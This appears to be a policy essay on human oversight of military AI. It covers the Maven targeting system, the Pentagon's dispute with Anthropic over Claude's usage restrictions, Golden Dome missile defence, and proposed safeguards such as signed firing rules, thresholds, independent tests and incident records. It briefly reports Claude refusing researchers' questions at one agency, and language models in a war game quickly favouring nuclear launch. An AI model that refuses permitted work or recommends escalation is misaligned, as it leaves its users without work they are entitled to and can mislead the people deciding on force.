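Maven is described as using computer vision to mark possible targets on live video with a yellow box. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen. The Pentagon's chief digital officer said this used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving the data between them by hand. The version of Maven at Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

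Maven has gained users even as targeting cells may have shrunk. It had more than 20,000 in May 2025, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 in 2026, based on Palantir's claim that the number has doubled every six months. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, told Tech Policy Press that every American combatant command uses it. More people can therefore see the same picture of a war, but most of them probably have no part in deciding what the software looks for or how it ranks what it finds.

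CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no error rates. Its analysis relies partly on Palantir documents and on demonstrations by the company and the Pentagon. We therefore know roughly how many targets American forces struck with Maven's help, but not how many of those strikes were mistakes.

A strike on a school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killed schoolchildren during the war. The United States has not disclosed whether AI was involved. Maven's wide use in the war makes AI involvement possible but does not establish it. An analyst might have trusted an old record of what the building was. Computer vision might have mislabelled an image, or a program might have ranked the site highly because of information a person had entered years before. A different person would have to answer for each of these mistakes.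 Until the government explains how the site became a target, outsiders have no good basis for judging whether Maven was at fault.

### When a company sets conditions

Until 2026 Maven's language features ran on Anthropic's AI model Claude. They let analysts question the system in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and no other supplier was ready to replace it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that defence leaders realised how indispensable the company was and what they risked by losing access to it.

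Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic and the Pentagon renegotiated their contract, the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for anything lawful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to drop the two restrictions. He said that current AI was not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons without endangering troops and civilians. Michael argued that the government should have the final say over how it used the technology.

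SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports Michael's account that his dispute with Anthropic followed a debate about how AI could be used in Golden Dome, the missile defence programme. He asked Amodei a hypothetical question about a missile attack, and the two sides disagree about the answer.

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates the exchange to early December 2025. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and the company's models could stop them. People familiar with the administration say Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract it had proposed would have allowed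 missile defence.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) places the meeting in January and reports that Michael asked about a single intercontinental missile. A defence official quoted in the article described Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic denied that too. The differences in date and detail may mean there were two conversations, or that people remembered the same one differently.

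Michael has partly supported Anthropic's side. According to Pirate Wires, he said that interceptors in orbit would have about 90 seconds to see and hit a missile, so automation was unavoidable, and that Anthropic was open to this. The remaining disagreement seems to have been about relying on exceptions. An official told Albergotti that "You can't lead tactical ops by exception", presumably because nobody can list every emergency in a contract.

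Whatever Amodei said, a contract of this kind works much like a firing rule that a leader signs in advance, because nobody has time to renegotiate it while missiles are in the air. The important difference is that a company wrote part of this rule. Voters can't remove Amodei, and few would have known that his company's terms applied to the armed forces. But they could not easily have learned of a restriction that Pentagon staff wrote either, and this one at least led to a public argument.

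### The government's answer

In response, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" on 3 March 2026, which lets the department keep the company's products out of its contracts. The government normally uses that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. President Trump had already told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

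Hegseth relied on two laws, and two courts reached different results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic under the first law, finding that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers a risk from "any person".

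The appeals court's reasoning bears on how much influence a model's makers have. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude once it was in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that they relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic later resolved the refusal problems.

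Two of the three judges accepted that a company can constrain a military operation through the way it trained a model months earlier. Critics have a similar fear about technical advisers in general. But the two judges were deciding whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and they gave him the benefit of the doubt on national security. They did not find that Anthropic had ever changed the outcome of an operation. The third judge thought the law applied only to malicious suppliers, as the California court had held about the other law.

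Seventeen former national security officials have since supported Anthropic's request for a new hearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their complaint that Hegseth announced his decision four days before he formally made it, with "rationales supplied after the fact". They also warn that companies may stop building in safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for any it dislikes. If they are right, the case has weakened an outside check on how the military uses AI. The government replies that elected leaders and the law should provide that check.

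The litigation continues. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

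In a CNBC interview on 20 November, partly reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael still called Anthropic "definitely" a risk and said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than Anthropic's own description of them. According to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), the Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work to other models by October.

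The episode partly supports both sides of the argument about technical advisers. The government proved it could drop a supplier whose conditions it disliked. But this took months, and according to Freedom Bunker the government kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. A commander who discovered an unwelcome restriction on the first night of a war would have had to accept it.

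The Pentagon now says it will never again depend on one model. Using several suppliers would make it harder for any one company to impose conditions, but the suppliers have their own conditions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its contracts forbid using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Whether that would cover an interceptor that fires without human approval depends on how the contract defines such a system and who interprets it. OpenAI also says companies should help inform these decisions but not make them alone.

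Albergotti cites an argument from the legal publication Lawfare that Congress should decide how the military may use AI, instead of leaving it to a negotiation between a defence secretary and the head of a start-up. That would involve far more people, but it would be slow, and Congress would still need technical advice about what any rule would do.

### Who can see inside Golden Dome

Outsiders know roughly who the main people are with Maven and Claude, but Golden Dome is less transparent. *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Pentagon forbade officials to talk about the programme. By August 2026, General Guetlein was publicly appealing to Congress to fund it.

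Something similar happened under Reagan, when most of the work on his shield was secret. According to AIP's article, officials announced the few successful demonstrations when the programme's leaders were due to appear before an important committee. One test in September 1986 came just in time for budget hearings. In both periods, officials had most reason to be open when they wanted money, so people outside could learn a fair amount about a programme's aims but much less about its failures.

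Members of Congress can see more than the public because they control the budget and can ask for secret briefings. But the public record on Golden Dome covers cost and schedule far more than firing rules, and does not show whether any member has examined the thresholds or the plan for raising the level of automation. Even the cost is disputed. If Guetlein is right that the Congressional Budget Office priced a different design from the one he is building, Congress's own analysts did not know enough about his design to price it.

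In 1984 Congress could send Carter into the weapons laboratories and publish his opinion through its Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, does some of the same work. In April 2025 it examined the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its command systems. According to CSIS, it found that the department had no framework to guide the effort and no goals against which to measure progress. So outsiders with the right access can still find important faults and make them public.

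The programme needs contractors, but their number is a poor measure of who has influence. More than 2,400 companies may compete for Golden Dome work, while a much smaller coalition is building the software that connects sensors to interceptors. If Maven is any guide, the few firms that design the shared software and its screens will have more influence than the many that supply parts. The relationship between AI companies and the Pentagon can also be hard to study. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that the news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

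Michael has said the military is developing procedures that would allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, SecurityWeek reports. Whoever drafts those procedures may have more influence over Golden Dome than any engineer. The drafters could be a small staff in his office or a large group that includes lawyers, commanders and allies.

It is too early to say that fewer people set the rules than before. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read his instructions on nuclear weapons, so consultation was not wide in the past. More companies, courts and former officials have argued in public about Claude's terms than ever argued about Eisenhower's instructions while they were in force. It is clearer that private companies now write some of the rules, and that a rule can now take effect through a model's training or a software setting, where few people would think to look.

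### Whether leaders decide less

A commander might lose control simply because there are more decisions than she can examine. If she works 12 hours a day and spends five minutes on each proposed strike, she can review 144 a day. If her forces strike 100 targets a day, she can approve each one herself. If Maven lets them strike 1,000, she can review about 14 per cent, and other people have to approve the rest under her general instructions.

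But the same software may bring more decisions to the general. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites reports that Central Command used Maven in the Iran war to get information to senior commanders within minutes instead of hours or days. In an earlier war, a junior officer might have had to act before the general knew anything. With faster reports, the general can decide the important cases herself and leave the routine ones to others. She can also slow the whole campaign if she thinks her staff are making mistakes.

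Public evidence does not establish which of these happened in the war. Finding out would require records of how many proposed targets senior commanders looked at, how long they spent on each and how often they refused. The number of strikes is not enough, because a thousand strikes in a day could result from many officers carefully approving each one or from one general signing a list.

The evidence about larger choices is better, and it does not suggest that leaders have become figureheads. Reagan pursued a missile shield despite his analysts' scorn, and Hegseth and Trump moved to expel a supplier that their own forces depended on. The Pentagon also told The Washington Post that a human would remain in the loop for every decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Post's report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried.

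That promise covers the last step, but advice can influence a leader well before then. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, said in the same report that the important question was how far AI would affect the human decision. He was commenting on a war game at King's College London in which many leading language models quickly favoured launching nuclear weapons. A president who had consulted such a model could reject its advice, as Reagan rejected his panel's doubts, and she would have better reason to do so if she knew how the model had behaved in the war game.

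## What human oversight has to contain

Most existing rules on military AI apply to weapons that can fire by themselves, and few apply to software that recommends what to fire at. The Pentagon's promise about nuclear weapons has the same limit.

### The rules in force

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). It requires these weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. American officials have deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible so that the level can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It can be enough that a person decided when, where and why to use the weapon, understood its limits and judged that its use would be lawful.

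Some of the directive's other requirements are more concrete. Testers must check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to fool it. If it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request an operator's input. Engineers must retest it after changing how it operates, for instance by retraining its software. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces use them, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

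The directive exempts systems from the senior review if they protect a crewed ship or a staffed base from very fast or very numerous attacks, an operator supervises them, and they engage objects rather than people. Phalanx fits this description, and so does Patriot in its automatic mode. Golden Dome fits it poorly, because the exemption is for local defence and the shield is meant to protect a country.

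As long as a person selects each incoming missile to engage, Golden Dome would count as semi-autonomous and would probably not need the senior review. General Guetlein's sliding scale would therefore move the system into a stricter category during a crisis, when officials would have no time to review it. The only practical answer is to review the system beforehand at its most automated setting.

The directive may have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. The law requires the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but not to tell the public.

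The short deadline worried Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona. In a letter to the Pentagon, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including cases that start with a targeting recommendation. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an accident, which could lead a host country to restrict American access to its bases.

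His question about recommendations goes beyond the 2023 directive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways noted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that the directive leaves out software that only recommends targets. Such software needs neither the tests nor the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap by treating the chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would update the existing definitions instead. Under either approach, officials would have to decide where the chain begins, since a weather forecast also influences which targets a commander attacks.

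Meanwhile, military planning is moving towards more automation. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that its AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". Both statements could be true, because the official was describing the present. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

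A 2021 Pentagon memo does cover decision support. Its six "responsible AI" tenets stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, but they are not formal instructions. Alissa Czyz, who led a Government Accountability Office review of AI projects, described it as "a memo, right, at the end of the day", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

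### Nuclear weapons and the law of war

Nuclear weapons have rules of their own. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order to use these weapons requires positive human action. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, in a political statement with no means of verification, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

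Guidance from the Biden administration went further than either by barring agencies from removing a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. The word "informing" extended the rule to advice and warning. Trump's memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum and its associated guidance. The replacement's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex may.

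The draft annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. A president could therefore decide to launch nuclear weapons at targets that software had chosen.

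The law of armed conflict binds the people who plan and carry out attacks, whatever tools they use, so it applies to their use of both weapons and decision-support software. They must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross warns that users who cannot predict or limit what an autonomous weapon will do may struggle to meet these duties. The Red Cross holds that decision-support software may inform a legal judgement but that a person must make it. The law does not specify how much time that person needs or what the screen must show.

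The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. For the restricted weapons, it has recommended human supervision and limits on the targets, area, duration and scale of use. An interceptor that attacks only missiles would belong in this group. The limit on area would be awkward for designers of orbital interceptors, which pass over most of the world.

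Governments have been discussing such a treaty for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. An expert group adopted its report by consensus in September 2026, according to a UN transcript. An earlier draft of its text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, but delegates did not agree that it would be legally binding.

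The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had just voted in a UN committee in favour of negotiating an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach that about 100 countries favoured, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

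| Rule | Status | Weapons that can fire by themselves | Software that only advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Pentagon policy, with waivers | Yes | No |
| Responsible AI tenets, 2021 | Guidance | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear clause in the 2025 defence act | Policy written into law | Nuclear weapons only | Only where it affects nuclear safeguards |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Political statement | Nuclear weapons only | No |
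| Law of armed conflict | Binding law | Yes | Yes, through the duties of the people who use it |
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | Agreement to develop an instrument | Yes, once states agree on one | No |

### Matching oversight to the time available

One alarm can lead to several decisions with different deadlines. Software may need to pass a track from one sensor to another within milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to take part. People can govern that step only through rules they set and tests they ran beforehand.

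The crew has between a few seconds and several minutes to decide whether to fire. A trained operator can veto a launch in that time if she has some evidence besides the software's label. The President may have up to half an hour to check the warning before the missile lands. She may have hours or days to decide how to respond to an attack on a base, which is enough time to hear advisers who disagree.

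Oversight can fail because officials apply the wrong kind, such as a four-second approval step or a hurried review of a strike that could wait. Officials should therefore choose the kind of oversight for each decision, and a good guide is how much harm another minute's delay would do.

The eight components below are useful at different times. Signed rules, a named person who controls the level of automation, disclosed thresholds and independent tests are useful before an attack, and qualified operators during it. Rival advisers help mainly before an attack and in the hours afterwards. Records and legislators help people find out what went wrong and change the rules.

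### Rules, automation levels and thresholds

Langley had no rule for who could act against the drones, and personnel there watched them for 17 nights. Engagement rules signed by a named leader would establish who can act, and would stop the leader and the engineers from blaming each other after a mistaken shot. Drafting Eisenhower's instructions exposed ambiguities about submarines and unidentified aircraft that nobody could have settled during an attack, which supports writing such rules in advance.

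A president might, however, sign 200 pages of rules that she has not understood, and would then carry the blame without having gained any control. Staff could reduce this risk by showing her a dozen cases, such as a rocket carrying astronauts, a foreign satellite passing close to an interceptor or an aircraft with a broken transponder. She would say in which cases the system should fire, and engineers would have to show that the software gives the same answers. Her rules should also expire after a year or when she leaves office, so that each president has to consider them afresh.

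No list of cases covers everything, so the rules also need a default for situations nobody foresaw. The default could differ between layers of the defence. It might be better to fire when a rocket is about to hit a base, but to hold fire when an unfamiliar object is over another country.

Guetlein's sliding scale needs a named person who may raise the level of automation. General Partridge's vague orders in the 1950s are a warning against leaving that authority unclear. The White House memorandum requires AI to respect the chain of command, which it defines as a designated succession of individuals, but it does not specify which individual may allow software to act without waiting for permission.

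If an attack kills or isolates that person, the power should pass down a list of successors, which could remain secret. Each successor would have to have narrower power than the one before, because someone far down the list might know little about the crisis. For example, the president might raise the level everywhere, while a general who could not reach her might raise it only for missiles heading towards the United States, and only for an hour.

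The third component would show the values behind a threshold. By the earlier formula, an engineer who sets a firing threshold of 1 per cent treats a missed missile as 99 times as bad as a false engagement. Engineers should write that ratio in plain words next to the setting, and the leader should accept or change it.

Few politicians would want to sign such a ratio, but governments do use figures to make similar choices. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. That figure is easier to defend because it concerns small risks spread over many people and because the public can debate it.

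A leader who is reluctant to say how much worse a missed missile is than a false engagement could reveal it through her choices. Suppose she would fire at an object with a 5 per cent chance of being a missile but hold fire at 2 per cent. Her threshold lies between the two, so she must regard a missed missile as between 19 and 49 times as bad as a false engagement. Engineers could set the software within that range without asking her to weigh lives in the abstract.

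Secrecy is a better objection, because an enemy could exploit a published threshold. Officials could give the figures to the president and a few cleared legislators, and publish only who approved them and when. It is hard to say how well any of this would work, because there is no public example of an armed force asking a leader to choose a firing threshold this way.

### Independent testers

People who build a system tend to test it for the problems they already have in mind, and they may want it to pass. The Air Force, for example, measured the results of its own planning experiments. Congress created the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the programmes would judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions.

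In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered this office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46. He said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Unnamed sources told CNN that the order followed the office's decision to oversee the testing of Golden Dome, though the timing does not prove a motive. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's draft, however, would give it the job of checking autonomous weapons against adversaries who adapt.

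There is no public account of whether the office has had to drop any Golden Dome tests. But half the staff would have to examine a programme that combines new satellites, interceptors and software, and whose first capability is promised by 2028. The office may rely more on data from the contractors and the Missile Defense Agency, which would weaken the reason for having the office.

The Government Accountability Office found gaps when it surveyed officials in charge of 10 AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said their requirements did not align with the responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once forces were using it. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were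 at an early stage. KJZZ reports that the group that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the others.

Even a generous budget would not cover enough flight tests to show that a system's rate of false engagements is acceptably low. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a false engagement, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 20 such tests, it could still be as high as 14 per cent. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests, and one flight test of an intercontinental missile defence can cost more than $200 million.

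Most tests therefore have to be simulations, and the testers need to design them independently of the engineers. They should write scenarios that the engineers have not seen and include harmless events that look dangerous. David Parnas's objection still applies, because testers can leave out a situation that nobody has imagined, but two groups that imagine different situations will leave out fewer.

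The strongest argument against more testing is that delay also kills people. Hegseth adopted this argument in a memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. The drone attack that killed three soldiers at Tower 22 shows why commanders want such rules.

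Much of the memo is compatible with independent testing. One good review is better than four duplicates, and the memo's provision for interim approvals could let a crew use a new system with a person in the loop while testers study its automatic mode. The memo is less reassuring about equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, which will not face extensive legal review. This may do little harm because a legal review is not a safety test. But the accidents with the Tornado and the Gettysburg's jets began with faulty identification, and testers could miss such a fault if they treated sensors as harmless because they cannot fire.

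Since 8 September, the Pentagon has required a person to review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The review could catch a coding mistake in a fire-control program, but the reviewer would not learn from it whether the threshold in the code reflects what the president wants.

### Qualified operators

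The gap between the West Point cadets and the civilians suggests that people can become better at checking a machine, although the experiment could not show that training caused the gap. CSET recommends that armed forces state clearly what each decision support system is for and teach its users where it fails.

In training, instructors should record separately how many wrong recommendations an operator stops and how many correct ones she refuses, rather than only the share of decisions she gets right. If an exercise contains 95 correct recommendations and five wrong ones, an operator who approves everything scores 95 per cent. That exceeds the 90 per cent that interceptor crews need to qualify, so if their exams were scored this way, a crew could pass without catching a single error.

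Operators who see many planted false labels in exercises may come to distrust a system that is nearly always right in the field. In missile defence, one unjustified refusal could let a warhead through. Separate scores would at least reveal this distrust, and instructors could adjust the number of planted errors. Training also cannot help an operator who has four seconds to decide and no second source of information.

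The White House memorandum orders a curriculum to teach national security staff about AI's capabilities and limits. This training is worthwhile, but general knowledge of AI does not qualify anyone to operate a particular console. If Horowitz and Kahn's finding about people with a little knowledge of AI holds for soldiers, a short course might make operators trust AI too much. An operator on the Gettysburg would have gained more from being told at the change of shift that the identification equipment was broken.

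The Senate committee's draft would put a new military command in charge of joint training for autonomous systems. The Pentagon wants to establish one by October 2027, but support for it in Congress looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

### Rival advisers

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the Stanford political scientist Alexander George set out a method for using disagreement among advisers. He accepted that officials compete and that each department promotes its own interests. He wanted presidents to organise this competition, rather than suppress it, so that every serious option had a capable advocate.

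George's method has three conditions. The advisers need roughly comparable resources, including information, analytical staff, access to the president and skill in argument. The president or a senior aide has to supervise the debate, for instance by finding an advocate for an option that nobody is defending. And the advisers must have enough time to answer one another.

The quarrel between Tizard and Lindemann illustrates the first condition, because after 1940 Churchill listened to Lindemann and not to Tizard. An official in George's supervising role would have brought in Tizard and Blackett and made Lindemann respond to their figures in front of Churchill.

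AI could help to equalise resources by giving a small office some of the analysis that once required a large staff. But relying on the same model for all the advisers would undermine the method, so the president would need at least two teams that use different models, and preferably different data. Each team should write down its first view before it sees the other's.

Telling a program to argue against the plan is easier but may work less well. In a 2001 experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups produced more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when someone was assigned to play devil's advocate. A program told to object is like the assigned devil's advocate. It may still find errors in a fuel calculation, where sincerity matters less.

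I. M. Destler, writing in the same journal in 1972, stressed the limits and drawbacks of George's scheme. It takes up a president's time, and the losing side may leak its case to the press. A president can also hear the whole debate and still do what she already wanted to do, much as Reagan went ahead despite his science panel's lukewarm advice. The scheme cannot prevent this, and in a democracy perhaps it should not, but it can ensure that she has heard the best objection and that a record of it exists.

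Multiple advocacy takes time, so it can't be used to decide a single interceptor shot, but it suits the writing of the firing rules very well. Engineers from a rival company could argue for a different threshold, diplomats could explain how another country would react to losing a spacecraft, and a commander could describe how many more missiles would get through with each extra safeguard.

### Records and incident reports

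After the mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021, reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. They would have needed different evidence if software had proposed the target. The Senate committee's draft would require autonomous systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The "logic" of a hand-written program is easy to record, but a large learned model may produce a plausible explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer. Investigators would be better off with the raw sensor data and the exact version of the software, so they could rerun the case. They would also want to know the threshold and level of automation at the time, who had set them, what appeared on the screen, and how long the operator had to respond. The Pentagon's September rule helps a little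 because it requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record which models and important datasets they used.

Near misses deserve as much attention as accidents. If operators catch nine wrong labels for every one that leads to a shot, a force that investigates only shootdowns sees one error in ten. Reports of near misses could reveal a fault before anyone dies, and might have exposed the one in the Gettysburg's identification equipment weeks before the accident.

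Sailors may stay silent if a report could end their careers. In civil aviation, NASA has partly addressed this problem since 1976 by collecting confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional breach of the rules can usually avoid a penalty for it, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

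A military version would be harder to run. A collection of every known weakness in American missile defences would be so valuable to a spy that few people could be allowed to read it, and its lessons would spread slowly. Analysts could keep the full reports secret and send crews short warnings, such as "do not treat a missing transponder reply as hostile this week".

### Legislators with access

Soldiers and officials could follow all these procedures and still keep the results among themselves. Congress can question them from outside, and the law already requires some reporting. The Pentagon must report to the defence committees each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and must notify Congress when it waives the directive's senior review. Both requirements cover only weapons, so a program that recommends targets could spread through every headquarters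 without being reported under either one.

The public learns much less. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2023 that the department could not comment on how the directive's review applied to any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about these reviews. Legislators with security clearances therefore have to be the ones to ask whether anyone has reviewed Golden Dome's automatic mode.

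Sceptics can reply that few members of Congress could judge a firing threshold, and that some would leak it. But Congress can borrow an expert, as Carter's 1984 study shows. A small group of cleared members with two or three engineers on its staff could do the same for Golden Dome. Leaks are a risk, but the congressional intelligence committees have handled comparable secrets since the 1970s.

Congress also becomes more important as companies lose influence. The White House memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on. This is sensible, since commanders should not find out in wartime that a supplier can switch off their software. But the policy also removes some of the leverage Anthropic used when it refused to drop its restriction on fully autonomous weapons. That leverage may have mattered more as a precedent than in practice.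 According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other leading model in such weapons.

The defence bill that would make several of these components law is still unfinished. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include strong safeguards. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. The incoming Democratic majorities have promised "intense oversight" of the Pentagon, particularly its contracts and investments. Because firing rules attract fewer headlines than contracts, a committee could conduct extensive oversight without examining those rules.

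### A track that could be a launch or debris

Gopalaswamy and Dant asked what Golden Dome would do with a track that could be either a launch or debris. Suppose a satellite detects a hot, fast-moving object near North Korea in peacetime. It may be a solid-fuel missile climbing, or a spent rocket stage burning up as it falls from orbit. The software estimates a 7 per cent chance that it is a missile, and an interceptor in orbit is close enough to reach it.

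In a system without the eight components, an engineer chose a threshold of 1 per cent years ago because it worked well in simulations. A staff officer raised the level of automation on Monday after a naval incident, and nobody has lowered it. The software fires at an object that turns out to be a rocket stage. Nobody dies, but Chinese and North Korean officers have watched an American weapon accelerate towards the region and must decide what the launch means. The president cannot explain it to them because the system kept no usable record. The engineer blames the staff officer for raising the level, and the staff officer blames the software for failing to recognise debris.

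In the other system, testers had run falling rocket stages through the software and discovered the confusion. The president then signed a rule that in peacetime the system may not fire over or near another country unless a second satellite also detects an object climbing. When she cannot be reached, only the head of Northern Command may relax this rule, and he has not done so. The second satellite shows the object descending, so the software holds fire. The operator sees both views and has 15 seconds to object. She agrees with holding fire, and her console logs the event as a near miss.

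In this invented example, the second satellite reports a climbing object for 95 per cent of real launches and 5 per cent of debris. If it confirms the first satellite's report, the chance of a missile rises from 7 to about 59 per cent; otherwise, it falls to 0.4 per cent. The table applies these figures to 2,000 tracks, of which 140 are missiles and 1,860 are debris.

| | Without the components | With the components |
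|---|---|---|
| Missiles engaged | 140 | 133 |
| Missiles let through | 0 | 7 |
| Pieces of debris engaged | 1,860 | 93 |

The second system does better even by the engineer's values. If a missed missile is 99 times as bad as a false engagement, the first system causes 1,860 units of harm and the second causes 93 + (7 × 99), or 786. The first would be better only if a missed missile were more than about 250 times as bad. Better evidence can also make a dispute about values matter less. If both systems used the second satellite, they would make the same decisions here with a threshold of 10 per cent as with 1 per cent, because 59 per cent is far above both thresholds and 0.4 per cent is below both.

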